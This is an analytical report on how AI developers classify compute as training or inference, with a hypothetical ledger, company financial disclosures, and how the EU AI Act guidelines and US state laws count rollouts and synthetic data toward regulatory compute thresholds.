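At $2,400 each, a thousand researchers would use $2.4 million of AI a day. In less than three days, that would exceed the price of DeepSeek-V3's whole training run. The real total could be higher, because the heaviest users raise the average well above the median. But list prices are not OpenAI's costs, so the comparison gives only a rough idea of the compute involved.

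Agents run in forward passes, so this work is inference when classified by operation, and the research budget pays for it. Some of it would be training if classified by effect and purpose. OpenAI staff told interviewers that Codex, the company's coding agent, helped generate key insights for pre-training GPT-6.2 Astra. The model's weights would probably be different without that compute, and the work was meant to improve the model.

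Yet on that reasoning almost any research could count as training compute, including an agent's memo on which project to fund. Developers have never counted the computers on which engineers write training code, and it would be odd to start counting that work only because an agent now does it. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* has a broad category of "development", where such work fits more naturally.

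An agent's effect on the final model is also hard to establish. Without an agent, an engineer might have written the same code a week later and trained the same model. An agent that restarts a crashed run may save time without changing the final weights. Much of the benefit may be speed, since research and infrastructure code was the largest category of agent use at OpenAI in January, and technical help and run monitoring have since grown notably.

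A narrower condition would keep research separate by counting compute as training only if the output itself enters a weight update, as text, scores or probabilities. Rollouts, a judge's grades and a teacher's probabilities all meet this condition, but code that an agent writes to run the training does not. Tests for selecting a checkpoint don't meet it either, which is a drawback because a developer could replace some training by testing a large number of candidates.

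Even with this condition, a company would need to know what each agent produced. OpenAI classifies its agents' tokens using Epoch AI's list of research activities, which puts both code and datasets under "build". But an agent that writes a data-loading program is doing research, while one that writes training examples is generating synthetic data. The research sessions could also become training samples. OpenAI already uses a model to judge whether agents succeeded at their tasks, which means many sessions include a task, an attempt and a result. If OpenAI trained on those sessions, they would change category, as customer answers do.

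A share of compute would be more informative than a dollar figure. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how they allocate compute. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that AI-driven research and development took about 12% of its research compute in the week of 13 to 20 July. If the 12% includes experiments that agents launched, some of it went to ordinary training runs and the agents' own inference took less than 12%.

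## How much does the counting convention change the reported inference share?

In a hypothetical example, an AI developer can truthfully report that inference takes 35%, 49% or 72% of its GPU-hours for the same work, depending on which forward passes it counts as inference. If it reports the share of FLOP instead, the 72% can fall to 39%.

### A ledger of 100 units

The table divides 100 units of GPU-hours among the company's activities. The amounts are invented, but rollouts take three times as many GPU-hours as updates, as in the Qwen3-235B run described earlier. The last three columns show what counts as inference under each convention, and the conventions roughly follow the three senses of the word: by budget, by purpose and by operation.

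| Activity | GPU-hours | Serving only | By purpose | By operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 10 | – | – | – |
| Reinforcement learning updates | 5 | – | – | – |
| Rollouts | 15 | – | – | 15 |
| Synthetic data | 8 | – | – | 8 |
| Evaluations | 4 | – | 4 | 4 |
| Research training experiments | 13 | – | – | – |
| Internal agents | 10 | – | 10 | 10 |
| Serving | 35 | 35 | 35 | 35 |
| **Inference share** | **100** | **35%** | **49%** | **72%** |

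The serving-only convention counts only work done for customers as inference. Sorting by purpose adds evaluations and internal agents, because they run a finished or nearly finished model and their output doesn't normally enter a weight update. Sorting by operation also adds rollouts and synthetic data, so it counts everything without a backward pass. Rollouts and synthetic data account for 23 of the 37 percentage points between the lowest and highest figures, and evaluations and internal agents account for the other 14.

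Assumptions within the rows also affect the inference share, but much less than the choice of convention does. The ledger treats research experiments entirely as training. If half of them were small reinforcement learning runs with the same ratio of rollouts to updates, about 5 more units would be forward passes, and the inference share by operation would be 77%. If half of the evaluations served to choose between checkpoints, sorting strictly by purpose would move 2 units to training and give an inference share of 47%.

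### The same work in FLOP

A GPU-hour at 40% utilisation does four times as much arithmetic as one at 10%. Suppose the chips reach 10% of their peak speed in everything that uses only forward passes and 40% in everything else. In units of one GPU-hour at full speed:

- forward-only work: 72 × 0.10 = 7.2
- work with backward passes: 28 × 0.40 = 11.2
- inference share by operation: 7.2 ÷ (7.2 + 11.2) = 39%

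The same conversion reduces the purpose-based share from 49% to 27% and the serving-only share from 35% to 19%. So defensible answers for this one company range from 19% to 72%.

The 39% share would fall to 24% if utilisation in generation were 5% rather than 10%. If the company generated text in 8-bit precision and trained in 16-bit, 10% utilisation in generation would represent twice as many operations on an H100, and the share would be 56%. The ledger's single rate for all forward passes is also crude, because a service with long prompts and short answers would do more arithmetic per GPU-hour than that rate implies.

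Two conventions can also give similar shares by coincidence. The serving-only share in GPU-hours (35%) is close to the share by operation in FLOP (39%), but more than half of the work counted in the 39% does not serve customers.

### Dollars, energy and tokens

Shares in dollars can differ from shares in GPU-hours because chips have different hourly prices. Rollouts and synthetic data can be generated on spare cloud chips, which cost about a quarter as much as reserved ones in the *RLBoost* experiments. At that discount, the 23 units of sample generation would cost as much as 5.75 units on reserved chips. The serving-only share would rise from 35% to 42%, because total spending is lower, while the share by operation would fall from 72% to 66%.

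List prices distort the inference share in the other direction. Suppose a company's list prices were three times its costs. If it valued internal agents at list prices, as OpenAI did, and everything else at cost, the 10 units of agent work would appear as 30, and the purpose-based share would rise from 49% to 58%.

Forward-only work's share of energy usually falls between its share of GPU-hours and its share of FLOP. A chip waiting for weights from memory does little arithmetic, but its memory is busy and it still draws much of its normal power. If generation drew 70% as much power per chip as training, forward-only work would take 64% of the energy, which is far closer to its share of GPU-hours than to its share of FLOP. An energy figure also depends on whether it covers only the chips or includes cooling and other equipment.

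Inference shares measured in tokens depend on model size. If every activity used a model of the same size, the same FLOP would process three times as many tokens in generation as in training, and forward-only work would account for 66% of the tokens. If the synthetic data instead came from a model a tenth as large, the same FLOP would generate ten times as much of it. The forward-only share would then rise to 79%, and the serving-only share would fall from 32% to 19%, even though customers received the same answers.

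| Unit | Serving only | By purpose | By operation | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU-hours | 35% | 49% | 72% | – |
| FLOP | 19% | 27% | 39% | 10% utilisation in generation, 40% in training |
| Dollars | 42% | 59% | 66% | Sample generation at a quarter of the normal price |
| Energy | 31% | 44% | 64% | Generation draws 70% of training power |
| Tokens | 32% | 45% | 66% | All models the same size |

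Even GPU-hours need a conversion when a company uses several kinds of chips. Anthropic runs its work on chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). An hour on one chip isn't equivalent to an hour on another, so adding them up requires a common unit, such as the number of H100-hours that would do the same work. The result depends on whether the company compares the chips by arithmetic speed, which matters most for training, or by memory bandwidth, which matters most for generation.

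### Two published shares

Denain and Wu put OpenAI's final training runs at 9.6% of its research spending in 2024, a total that excludes serving. The other 90.4% isn't all inference, because experiments and unreleased models involve a lot of ordinary training.

Denain and Wu appear to count rollouts as part of the final run, since they assume low utilisation for reinforcement learning, but they leave out synthetic data. Under this rule, final runs would take 30 of the ledger's 65 research units, or 46%, if all the pre-training and reinforcement learning belonged to released models. Excluding rollouts would reduce that share to 23%, and including synthetic data would raise it to 58%. OpenAI's true figure could change by a similar factor, so the 9.6% estimate is comparable only with estimates that treat rollouts and synthetic data in the same way.

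Chipmakers report inference as a share of hardware sales. In February 2024 Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, estimated that about 40% of the company's data-centre revenue over the past year had been for inference. That share depends on what buyers plan to do with chips they will use for years. Many of these chips can switch between generating text and training models, and a buyer can change its plans without telling Nvidia.

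The statement also did not specify whether rollouts count as training or inference. That omission would matter much more in a similar statement today. A customer who buys chips to generate rollouts runs inference software on them and may well describe the purchase as inference capacity. Chip sales for "inference" could therefore grow because more people use AI products, because developers train with more reinforcement learning, or both.

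### How company accounts divide compute

Many companies report *cost of revenue*, the cost of delivering what customers bought, separately from research and development. Rollouts would normally fall under research, so cost of revenue is closest to the serving-only convention. But it can include costs other than compute, such as payment fees and customer support, and it can exclude the cost of some answers the company gives to users.

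Free users are the main difficulty. Serving them uses the same chips as serving paying customers but brings in no subscription revenue. A company could count this expense in cost of revenue, as part of running the product, or in marketing, as a way to win subscribers. Suppose 10 of the ledger's 35 serving units go to free users and revenue equals the cost of 70 units. *Gross margin*, the share of revenue left after cost of revenue, is then 50% with free users included and 64% without them. Operating profit is the same either way, because the expense only moves from one line to another.

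The reported share also depends on how a company counts shared clusters and idle time. If the 15 units of rollouts ran on chips rented for serving, and the company counted all work on that cluster as serving because that was its main use, serving would rise from 35% to 50% of the total. If 14 of the 35 serving units were idle time, a company that counts only busy hours would report serving as 21 of 86 units, or 24%.

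OpenAI's 2025 accounts show why payments to a supplier are a poor substitute for such rules. The journalist Ed Zitron obtained the accounts, and the *Financial Times* verified the reporting. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, summarises them as showing revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion. Payments to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest compute supplier, made up about 81% of cost of revenue and close to half of all costs.

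OpenAI's payments to Microsoft show how much it depends on one supplier, but not how it used the compute, and they can cover things other than chips. They therefore don't establish that half of OpenAI's spending, or 81% of any total, went on inference. Half of $34 billion is $17 billion. If all of that had been cost of revenue, the total cost of revenue would have been about $21 billion, far more than OpenAI's sales, so some of the money probably paid for research compute instead.

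### Anthropic's registration statement

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a company files before selling shares to the public in the United States, gives some of the best available figures for a leading developer. Anthropic filed it on 26 October 2026 and marked the prospectus as preliminary, so the contents may change.

Anthropic's filing reports compute and infrastructure as a single expense, which rose to $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026 from $2.334 billion a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). This total does not separate training from inference. It also covers more than chip time if "infrastructure" includes storage and networks.

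*Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that most of this total went to research and development, with less than a third estimated to have gone to serving Claude customers. This split is measured in dollars and uses a convention close to serving only. The imaginary company's 35% under that convention is slightly above Anthropic's figure.

Anthropic's research compute, more than two thirds of its total, isn't all training in the engineer's sense. It includes rollouts, and normally synthetic data, evaluations and internal agents too. In the ledger, 37 of the 65 units outside serving are forward passes. If Anthropic used 30% of its compute for serving and its research had the same composition as the ledger's, inference counted by operation would be about 70% of the total. That composition is only an assumption, but the example shows that most of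 a company's compute can go to research even when most of it is inference.

The split is bound to involve some estimation. Forlini describes software that Anthropic built over several years to decide which work runs on which chips across its cloud providers, so a provider's bill shows how much capacity Anthropic rented but not how much of it served customers. Anthropic would need its own logs and a rule for idle and shared chips. "Claude customers" could also mean only those who pay or everyone who uses Claude. If free users account for a large part of the traffic, the two readings could differ by several percentage points.

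The classification greatly affects how profitable Anthropic looks. Revenue in the first half of the year was $16.286 billion, and 45% of it was left after all compute and infrastructure costs. If Anthropic deducted only the compute for customers, more than 81% would be left. Palazzolo's headline, *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, gives a figure much closer to the second. If that margin covers the same six months and deducts only the cost of serving customers, that cost was at most $2.4 billion, or 27% of the compute expense. That would fit Downing's "less than a third", but a margin with different deductions could also be 85% by coincidence.

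Anthropic also divides its revenue by its total compute expense, which doesn't require separating training from inference. *Anthropic’s IPO* (Lorica, 2026) reports that revenue per dollar of compute rose from about $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, with the cost of training new models included. Moving rollouts from one category to another doesn't change this ratio. However, it can't show what the compute was for, since it rises whether Anthropic serves customers more efficiently, raises prices or cuts research.

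The ratio has since fallen to a little over $1.70 of revenue per dollar of compute and infrastructure spending. *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $17 billion from an updated filing. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (Josh You) puts that quarter's compute and infrastructure spending at nearly $10 billion. The fall could reflect a new training run, chips rented ahead of demand or cheaper products, and the ratio alone doesn't show which.

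Net losses are even less useful for this purpose. Rubio-Licht attributes the third-quarter loss of $23.3 billion largely to computing costs, but a loss of that size on $17 billion in revenue implies about $40 billion in total expenses, and compute was only a quarter of that. EconoTimes reports that $72.4 billion in expenses came from revaluing financial liabilities in the first half of the year, when the net loss was $80.7 billion.

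Future commitments can't yet be divided between training and inference. Rubio-Licht reports that Anthropic expects to spend more than $895 billion in the coming years, mostly on infrastructure, including about $448 billion by the end of 2030. Anthropic can decide what to run on the chips when it gets them. It also plans to lease more data-centre capacity directly, under a programme called Anthropic Direct. Depending on how accountants classify a lease, part of the payments may appear as interest instead of compute expense, which would change the inference share measured in dollars even if the computing work stayed the same.

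### Trends that come from the count

If a company switched from the serving-only convention to sorting by operation, its reported inference share would immediately rise from 35% to 72%. Such a change is easy to spot if the company announces it, but harder to notice when the rule stays the same and the company moves its rollouts, for example from a research cluster to idle serving chips whose whole cost it books as serving.

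Even when labels and clusters stay fixed, a change in training methods can look like a change in demand. Suppose the imaginary company had spent 25 units on pre-training, 1 on reinforcement learning updates and 4 on rollouts a year earlier, and the same amounts as now on everything else. Inference's share of GPU-hours, counted by operation, would have risen from 61% to 72% in a year, even though customers received 35% of the GPU-hours in both years.

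The counting convention can determine whether the reported inference share rises or falls. The company's internal agents could plausibly use four times as many GPU-hours, given a similar rise in spending at OpenAI between August and October 2026. The total would then increase from 100 to 130 units. The serving-only share would fall from 35% to 27%, while the purpose-based share would rise from 49% to 61%.

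Better software can also change the share measured in GPU-hours without changing the share measured in FLOP. If engineers doubled utilisation in generation from 10% to 20%, the same text would take 36 GPU-hours instead of 72. Forward-only work would fall from 72% to 56% of GPU-hours, but its share of FLOP would stay at 39% because the chips would do the same arithmetic. The company might use the freed chips to generate more text, which would raise the FLOP share.

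Serving's share of compute spending can also fall while the amount spent on it grows. Anthropic's compute spending is increasing about fourfold a year, from $433 million in 2023 (You). At that rate, serving could fall from 49% to 35% of the total in one year and still almost triple in absolute terms. A falling share is therefore not evidence that a company is using less compute for its customers, or that training is taking compute away from them.

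### What a comparable figure has to include

To compare two inference shares, a reader needs to know more than the percentages:

- which activities count as inference, and in particular where rollouts, synthetic data, evaluations and internal agents go
- the unit, with the precision and utilisation for any FLOP figure that comes from chip time
- the total that the share refers to, such as all compute, research compute or chip sales
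- the treatment of free users, shared clusters and idle chips
- whose chips the figure covers, since a cloud company may serve a developer's model on its own hardware
- the period, and whether earlier figures follow the same rules

Publishing the rows of the ledger would be better still, because readers could apply whichever convention suited their question. But one sentence can be enough for a useful comparison. The imaginary company could report that in the first half of 2026 it used 35% of its GPU-hours, including idle time on reserved chips, to serve free and paying users, and 23% to generate training samples. A rival that classified rollouts as inference could add the two numbers and compare the total with its own.

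## How do existing laws count this compute?

The European Commission's guidelines count the compute used to generate private training data as training compute, including for samples that the developer throws away. California's law, the closest US counterpart, mentions reinforcement learning but not the generation of samples for it. Neither text mentions rollouts, so a developer near a compute threshold has to work out from more general wording whether rollouts count toward it.

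### The EU definition

The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them. If a model poses *systemic risk*, its developer must also evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Article 51(2) presumes that a model is capable enough to be classified as posing systemic risk if the "cumulative amount of computation used for its training" exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

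The article doesn't explain what that amount includes. Recital 111, part of the explanatory text before the articles, includes all computation for activities meant to make the model more capable before it is deployed. Its examples are fine-tuning, pre-training and the generation of synthetic data. Under this definition, whether computation counts depends on its purpose. Courts use recitals to interpret a law, but a recital is not binding on its own.

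An annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) says that, as a general rule, developers should count all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities. The recital refers instead to compute that developers intended to improve the model, so the two can differ. For example, compute used to answer customers isn't intended to improve the model, but it contributes to the model's capabilities if those conversations later become training data.

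Paragraph 118 of the guidelines gives "training compute" two definitions:

- For a model without systemic risk, it is the compute "directly contributing to parameter updates".
- For a model with systemic risk, and for deciding whether a model has it, it is the cumulative amount of compute used to train the model.

The narrower definition therefore applies at the 10^23 FLOP threshold, above which the Commission normally regards a model that generates language, images or video as general-purpose. The broader definition applies at the 10^25 FLOP threshold. The table shows how the annex treats particular kinds of compute under the broader definition.

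| Compute used for | Counts? | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Updating the model's weights | Yes | At any stage of training |
| Generating private synthetic data | Yes | If the developer keeps 10 samples out of 100, all 100 count |
| Training weights that the developer merges into the model or starts from | Yes | – |
| Generating public synthetic data | No | It may be impossible to tell from other public data |
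| Purely diagnostic work | No | Evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) |
| Research that helps only through what people learn from it | No | Exploratory projects, failed experiments with synthetic data |
| Training the parent model in distillation | No | Even if parent and student are the same model |
| Training reward models and other auxiliary models | No | – |
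| Recomputing intermediate results to save memory | No | – |

For private synthetic data, this amounts to full attribution without the teacher's own training. For public data, it amounts to marginal attribution.

Developers may use any estimation method, provided that in their best judgement the result is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. They must document their assumptions. Every operation counts equally whatever its precision, so generating text using 8-bit numbers doesn't reduce the total.

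### Legal status and later changes

The guidelines are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the European Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, according to its *General FAQ*. The Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

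The EU has since amended the Act, but apparently not this part of it. The "Digital Omnibus on AI", which became applicable in July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems and banned apps that create fake nude images, among other changes. *EU AI Act News* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, lists no changes to how compute is counted. It gives two dates in 2026 for the guidelines on general-purpose models. At least one of them, 18 July 2026, appears to be a mistake, since the European Commission's page gives 18 July 2025.

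The threshold may change before the counting rule does. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but by April 2026 it had not committed to doing so (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*).

### Rollouts under the EU rule

Rollouts most likely count toward the 10^25 threshold under the general rule, because they contribute to the model's capabilities. They also fit the description of private synthetic data. On either basis, the developer should include every rollout, even those it discards because all the rollouts in a group got the same reward.

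It is less clear whether they count under the narrower definition. Generating a rollout changes no weights, but the next update depends on it, and the guidelines don't explain what "directly contributing" means. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) use the same phrase in *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study by outside experts for the Commission's Joint Research Centre. They would count a computation if the answer to either of two questions is yes:

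1. Does it update the final model's weights?
2. Does it create inputs for training that depend on the model's current state?

Rollouts pass the second test. The study illustrates this with AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned by self-play. Choosing one move in self-play took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, and training on that move took about 10^11. Counting only the training passes would have left out more than 99% of the compute.

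The narrower definition matters most for companies that build on other developers' models. Under the guidelines, such a company takes on a developer's duties if its changes use more than a third of the original model's training compute. Suppose the original model took 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and the company adds reinforcement learning, training on one in ten of the tokens it generates. If the updates use 6 × 10^23 FLOP, the rollouts use 2 × 10^24. The updates alone are 20% of the original compute, but the updates and rollouts together are 87%. The company therefore takes on a developer's duties only if the rollouts count, which depends on the meaning of "directly".

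### Other gaps in the annex

The annex excludes the training of reward models but doesn't mention the forward passes in which they score rollouts. Under the general rule, those passes probably count, because the scores determine how the weights change. Erben and colleagues recommend counting the forward passes of frozen reward and teacher models, but not the compute used to train those models. They would also count the passes of a reference model, because its output is useful only for the model in training. In the one case they worked through, a 405-billion-parameter model called Tülu, the reference passes and the updates together took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP. That was roughly a hundred-thousandth of the compute used to train the original model, so the classification made no practical difference, though it would in a large reinforcement learning run with a full-size judge.

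Whether the compute used to train specialist models counts toward the final model depends on how the developer combines them. Suppose a developer trains ten copies of a base model in different fields, using 3 × 10^23 FLOP for each. If it merges their weights, the 3 × 10^24 FLOP of specialist training counts. If it instead trains a single student model to match the specialists, as several developers do, their training doesn't count because they are parent models in distillation. The final model may have much the same abilities either way.

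The exemption for public data sets no condition on who generated the data or when it became public. The stated reason is that public synthetic text may look like any other public text. That makes sense for a developer that downloads a dataset without knowing its origin, but not for one that generated the dataset itself and has the logs. Read literally, the exemption would still let the second developer remove the generation compute from its total by publishing the text. In the earlier example of a large teacher model generating training text for a small student model, publication would reduce the student's total from 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP. The Commission could reply that generating the text still contributed to the model's capabilities, but the exemption is the more specific provision.

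The compute used to generate discarded samples counts, but the compute used in failed experiments with synthetic data does not, and the line between the two is vague. A developer that generates a million solutions and keeps the best tenth must count the compute for all of them. If it keeps none because the method didn't work, it can leave all of that compute out. Most real projects fall in between. A team might try eight prompts and use only one for the final dataset. The other seven trials look like experiments if the team ran them first on small samples, but like discarded data if it ran all eight at full scale and then chose the best.

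The wording on evaluations is also ambiguous. Only "purely diagnostic" tests are exempt, so compute spent on a test used to select the best of several checkpoints arguably counts. But the annex lists model evaluations as an example of diagnostic work without distinguishing those used for selection, so a developer could reasonably read the exemption as covering all evaluations.

Training after release is also hard to classify. Recital 111 refers to activities "prior to deployment", but the European Commission treats all later development by the same company as part of the same model's life, and expects developers who start below the threshold to keep monitoring their compute throughout it. Updates to a model already in use therefore seem to count. In a live training loop like Cursor's, it is unclear whether the compute used to generate answers for customers also counts.

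### A run near the EU threshold

Consider a model with 100 billion active parameters. Its developer pre-trains it on 14 trillion tokens, generates 6 trillion tokens of rollouts in reinforcement learning and uses 1 trillion of them for updates. The compute is:

- pre-training: 6 × 10^11 × (14 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP
- updates: 6 × 10^11 × 10^12 = 6 × 10^23 FLOP
- rollouts: 2 × 10^11 × (6 × 10^12) = 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP

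The threshold is 10^25 FLOP, and whether the model exceeds it depends on the rollouts.

| What the developer counts | Total FLOP | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training only | 8.4 × 10^24 | No |
| Pre-training and updates | 9.0 × 10^24 | No |
| Pre-training, updates and rollouts | 1.02 × 10^25 | Yes |
| The same, by the annex's literal formula | 1.26 × 10^25 | Yes |

The last row comes from an inconsistency in the annex. Its text describes training compute as the number of full passes multiplied by the operations in a full pass, where a full pass is a forward and a backward pass together. The formula below it multiplies the number of *forward* passes by the operations in a full pass. The two agree for pre-training, where every forward pass has a matching backward pass. Generating a rollout takes only forward passes, so the formula counts 6N FLOP per token for work that takes 2N. The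 rollouts then come to 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP instead of 1.2 × 10^24. The Commission probably didn't intend this, and a developer that counts 2N would be following the text.

The annex also offers a simpler formula, 6 × P × D, in which P is the *total* number of parameters. The formula is only for some large "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token, so it excludes mixtures of experts. A footnote requires the number of parameters to be well above a twelfth of the number of tokens in the context, which is meant to ensure that attention adds negligible compute. Any modern language model meets that condition. "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models", the paper cited for the formula, applies the test to the model's width, which is far smaller than the number of parameters. With the correct test, attention would not be negligible for very long rollouts.

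### The hardware method and the error margin

The annex also lets developers convert chip time into FLOP. For rollouts, this gives the right count only if the developer measures chip utilisation during rollouts separately. If H100s generated the 6 trillion tokens at 5% of their 16-bit peak, they would take about 6.7 million GPU-hours. The annex's examples assume 50% utilisation. Using that figure for those hours would raise the rollout count from 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP to 1.2 × 10^25, and the model's total to 2.1 × 10^25. None of the annex's eight worked examples separates rollouts from other training.

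Even without that mistake, the two methods often disagree. Erben and colleagues examined 23 pairs of estimates and found that they differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. At that ratio, a run that comes to 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP by one method could come to 7.3 × 10^24 by the other. Erben and colleagues therefore proposed that developers report both figures and use their geometric mean (the square root of their product). The Commission lets developers choose one method.

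All four totals in the table are within 30% of 1.02 × 10^25. If a developer left out the rollouts and reported 9.0 × 10^24, the figure would therefore be within the permitted margin. But the European Commission introduced the margin because precise estimates can be hard to obtain, especially before training ends. The margin presumably doesn't cover a developer that knows how many tokens it generated and chooses to omit them.

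A judge model could add as much compute as generating the rollouts. If a judge with 100 billion active parameters read every rollout once, it would use another 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, bringing the total to 1.14 × 10^25. Under a rule that counted judging but not generating, the total would again be 1.02 × 10^25, because judging and generating take the same number of forward passes.

The counting rule also affects when the developer has to act. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that the model will meet it. Under the guidelines, it should estimate the model's compute before the large pre-training run begins, so the developer in this example would have to forecast its rollouts months in advance. If it planned only half as much reinforcement learning, the forecast would be 9.3 × 10^24 FLOP and no notification would be due. If it then decided to double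 the amount, the model would cross the threshold about nine tenths of the way through the extended run. The notification gives compute to two significant figures, so the developer would report 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP, the same figure as the threshold.

### California, New York and the revoked federal order

The US texts set their main threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's, and contain much less about what to count.

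| Text | Threshold | Stages it names | Sample generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, recital 111 | 10^25 | Pre-training, synthetic data generation, fine-tuning | Names synthetic data, not rollouts |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, other material modifications | Names neither |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | 10^26 | Largely follows California | Largely follows California |
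| US executive order 14110 (revoked) | 10^26 | None | Names neither |

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires developers of the largest models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Its compute total includes computing for the original training run and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Because reinforcement learning can't happen without rollouts, "computing for" it most naturally includes them. A developer could object that the list describes changes to a model, and that only the updates change it. A run ten times as large as the one above would total 9.0 × 10^25 operations without rollouts and 1.02 × 10^26 with them, so the interpretation determines whether it exceeds California's threshold of 10^26.

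Synthetic data made before pre-training is harder to fit into California's wording, because generating it is neither part of the training run nor a modification of an existing model. The law may therefore count rollouts, which the EU's annex doesn't name, but leave out this synthetic data, which recital 111 covers. It also doesn't address discarded samples, judge models or the training of a teacher model.

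New York's RAISE Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025, defined a frontier model differently. The model had to exceed 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in compute, counting only the "final training run". The cost of generating training text beforehand would have been hard to include. A model distilled from a frontier model also counted as a frontier model if its compute cost more than $5 million. This rule avoided dividing a teacher's compute among its students, because a student's status depended on which model it was distilled from. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought the law close to California's.

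Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, applied to models "trained using" more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. It did not list which stages counted, so the total would have excluded rollouts under the engineer's definition of training but included them under a definition by purpose. The order also required companies to report clusters with a theoretical capacity above 10^20 operations per second, or roughly 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision. This capacity depends on the hardware a company owns, so it is the same whether the chips generate text or update weights.

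The US texts count "integer or floating-point operations", but the EU counts only floating-point ones. Developers can run models using integer arithmetic to save memory and time. If they generated rollouts that way, a literal reading of the AI Act would leave out the integer operations. The EU's instruction to count all operations equally would not change this, because it refers only to floating-point precision.

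California's law contains no counting method comparable to the Commission's annex. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, published in February 2025, identified only one other publicly available set of guidelines for such counts, from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies. Developers covered by US law can therefore choose a convention more freely, but with less assurance that a regulator will accept it.

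### Can developers trace synthetic data to a model?

During the Commission's 2025 consultation, an industry submission titled *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act* called for dropping synthetic data from the count. It argued that the compute used to generate data has no direct connection to the data in the final training mix, because developers rarely use a whole synthetic dataset and can't isolate the compute behind the portion they do use.

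The Commission's rule on discarded samples removes much of this difficulty. A developer counts the compute used to generate the whole dataset, so it doesn't need to find out how much went into the tenth that survived. It can estimate the total by multiplying the number of tokens the generator read and wrote by 2N FLOP, where N is the generator's number of active parameters. This estimate should usually be accurate enough for a 30% margin. The submission itself includes a request that the Commission accept "robust estimation methods" for training compute in general.

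The objection is more convincing for data with a complicated history. A company may have built a private collection over several years, using generators it no longer runs and for models it never released. It may also have bought text from a supplier that won't disclose its model's size. Erben and colleagues give the example of UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers from 17 models, many of them closed. The annex requires developers to count private synthetic data and doesn't limit this to data they generated themselves, so a buyer would have to guess how much compute the supplier used.

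### Should reusable data count?

Erben and colleagues oppose counting most synthetic data for a different reason. A finished dataset keeps its value after training ends and can be used to train other models, so they compare generating it to collecting text written by people, which no one includes in training compute. They also want the compute count to be the same whether a company generates its data or buys it. They would count only data that depends on the current state of the model being trained, though they acknowledge that recital 111 lists synthetic data generation as part of training compute.

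Their distinction separates rollouts from rewritten web pages fairly well, but it doesn't always give a clear answer. Rollouts can be reusable too. *Don't Discard Your Rollouts*, for example, proposes training students on a teacher's old attempts. In the Tülu example, the study puts answers written by an earlier version of the model in the reusable category, along with answers from outside models. Very similar text would therefore count if the model wrote it during reinforcement learning, but not if it did so the day before training began. The EU rule avoids this problem because it counts both kinds of text as long as they stay private.

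Excluding the compute used to produce reusable data would also leave out much of what makes some models capable. If a developer spends 10^25 FLOP generating and filtering text so that a small model can learn from it with little training compute, the model will count as a small project under a threshold that excludes the data work. Counting the full amount can overstate the data's contribution, because another developer might get equally good text from a generator a tenth the size.

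### Should post-training count at all?

In 2024, Heim and Koessler recommended leaving fine-tuning out of the total because they considered post-training compute too small for tracking it to bring much benefit. In the example above, however, updates and rollouts together come to 21% of pre-training compute.

Heim also co-wrote the 2025 study, which recommends counting every computation that directly contributes to weight updates unless there is a clear reason to exclude it. He and his co-authors write that a year earlier they would probably not have foreseen the shift towards post-training. Their evidence was Erdil's estimate for DeepSeek-R1, which was much too high, but post-training has grown since then, which supports their conclusion.

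The study would still let developers skip detailed tracking of techniques that together use less than 20% of total training compute, unless the regulator asked for it. Updates and rollouts make up 17.6% of the example's total, so its developer could have left out all of its reinforcement learning and arrived at 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP. The Commission did not adopt this exemption, which would make no difference for a model far from the threshold but could determine whether a model close to it falls above or below.

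### Incentives near the line

A broad count can discourage useful work on models just below a threshold. According to the industry submission, developers might avoid minor safety changes if the extra compute would push a model over 10^25 FLOP, and a small company could become responsible for a systemic-risk model after a slight modification. The Commission's one-third rule largely resolves the second concern. The first still applies to the original developer, since in the example even the last tenth of the reinforcement learning run could be safety training.

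Exempting safety training would remove that incentive, but Erben and colleagues advise against it because the same technique can make a model both safer and more capable. For example, reinforcement learning that teaches a model to follow instructions reliably can do both. A developer could also relabel ordinary training as safety work, and the regulator would have to judge the purpose of every run.

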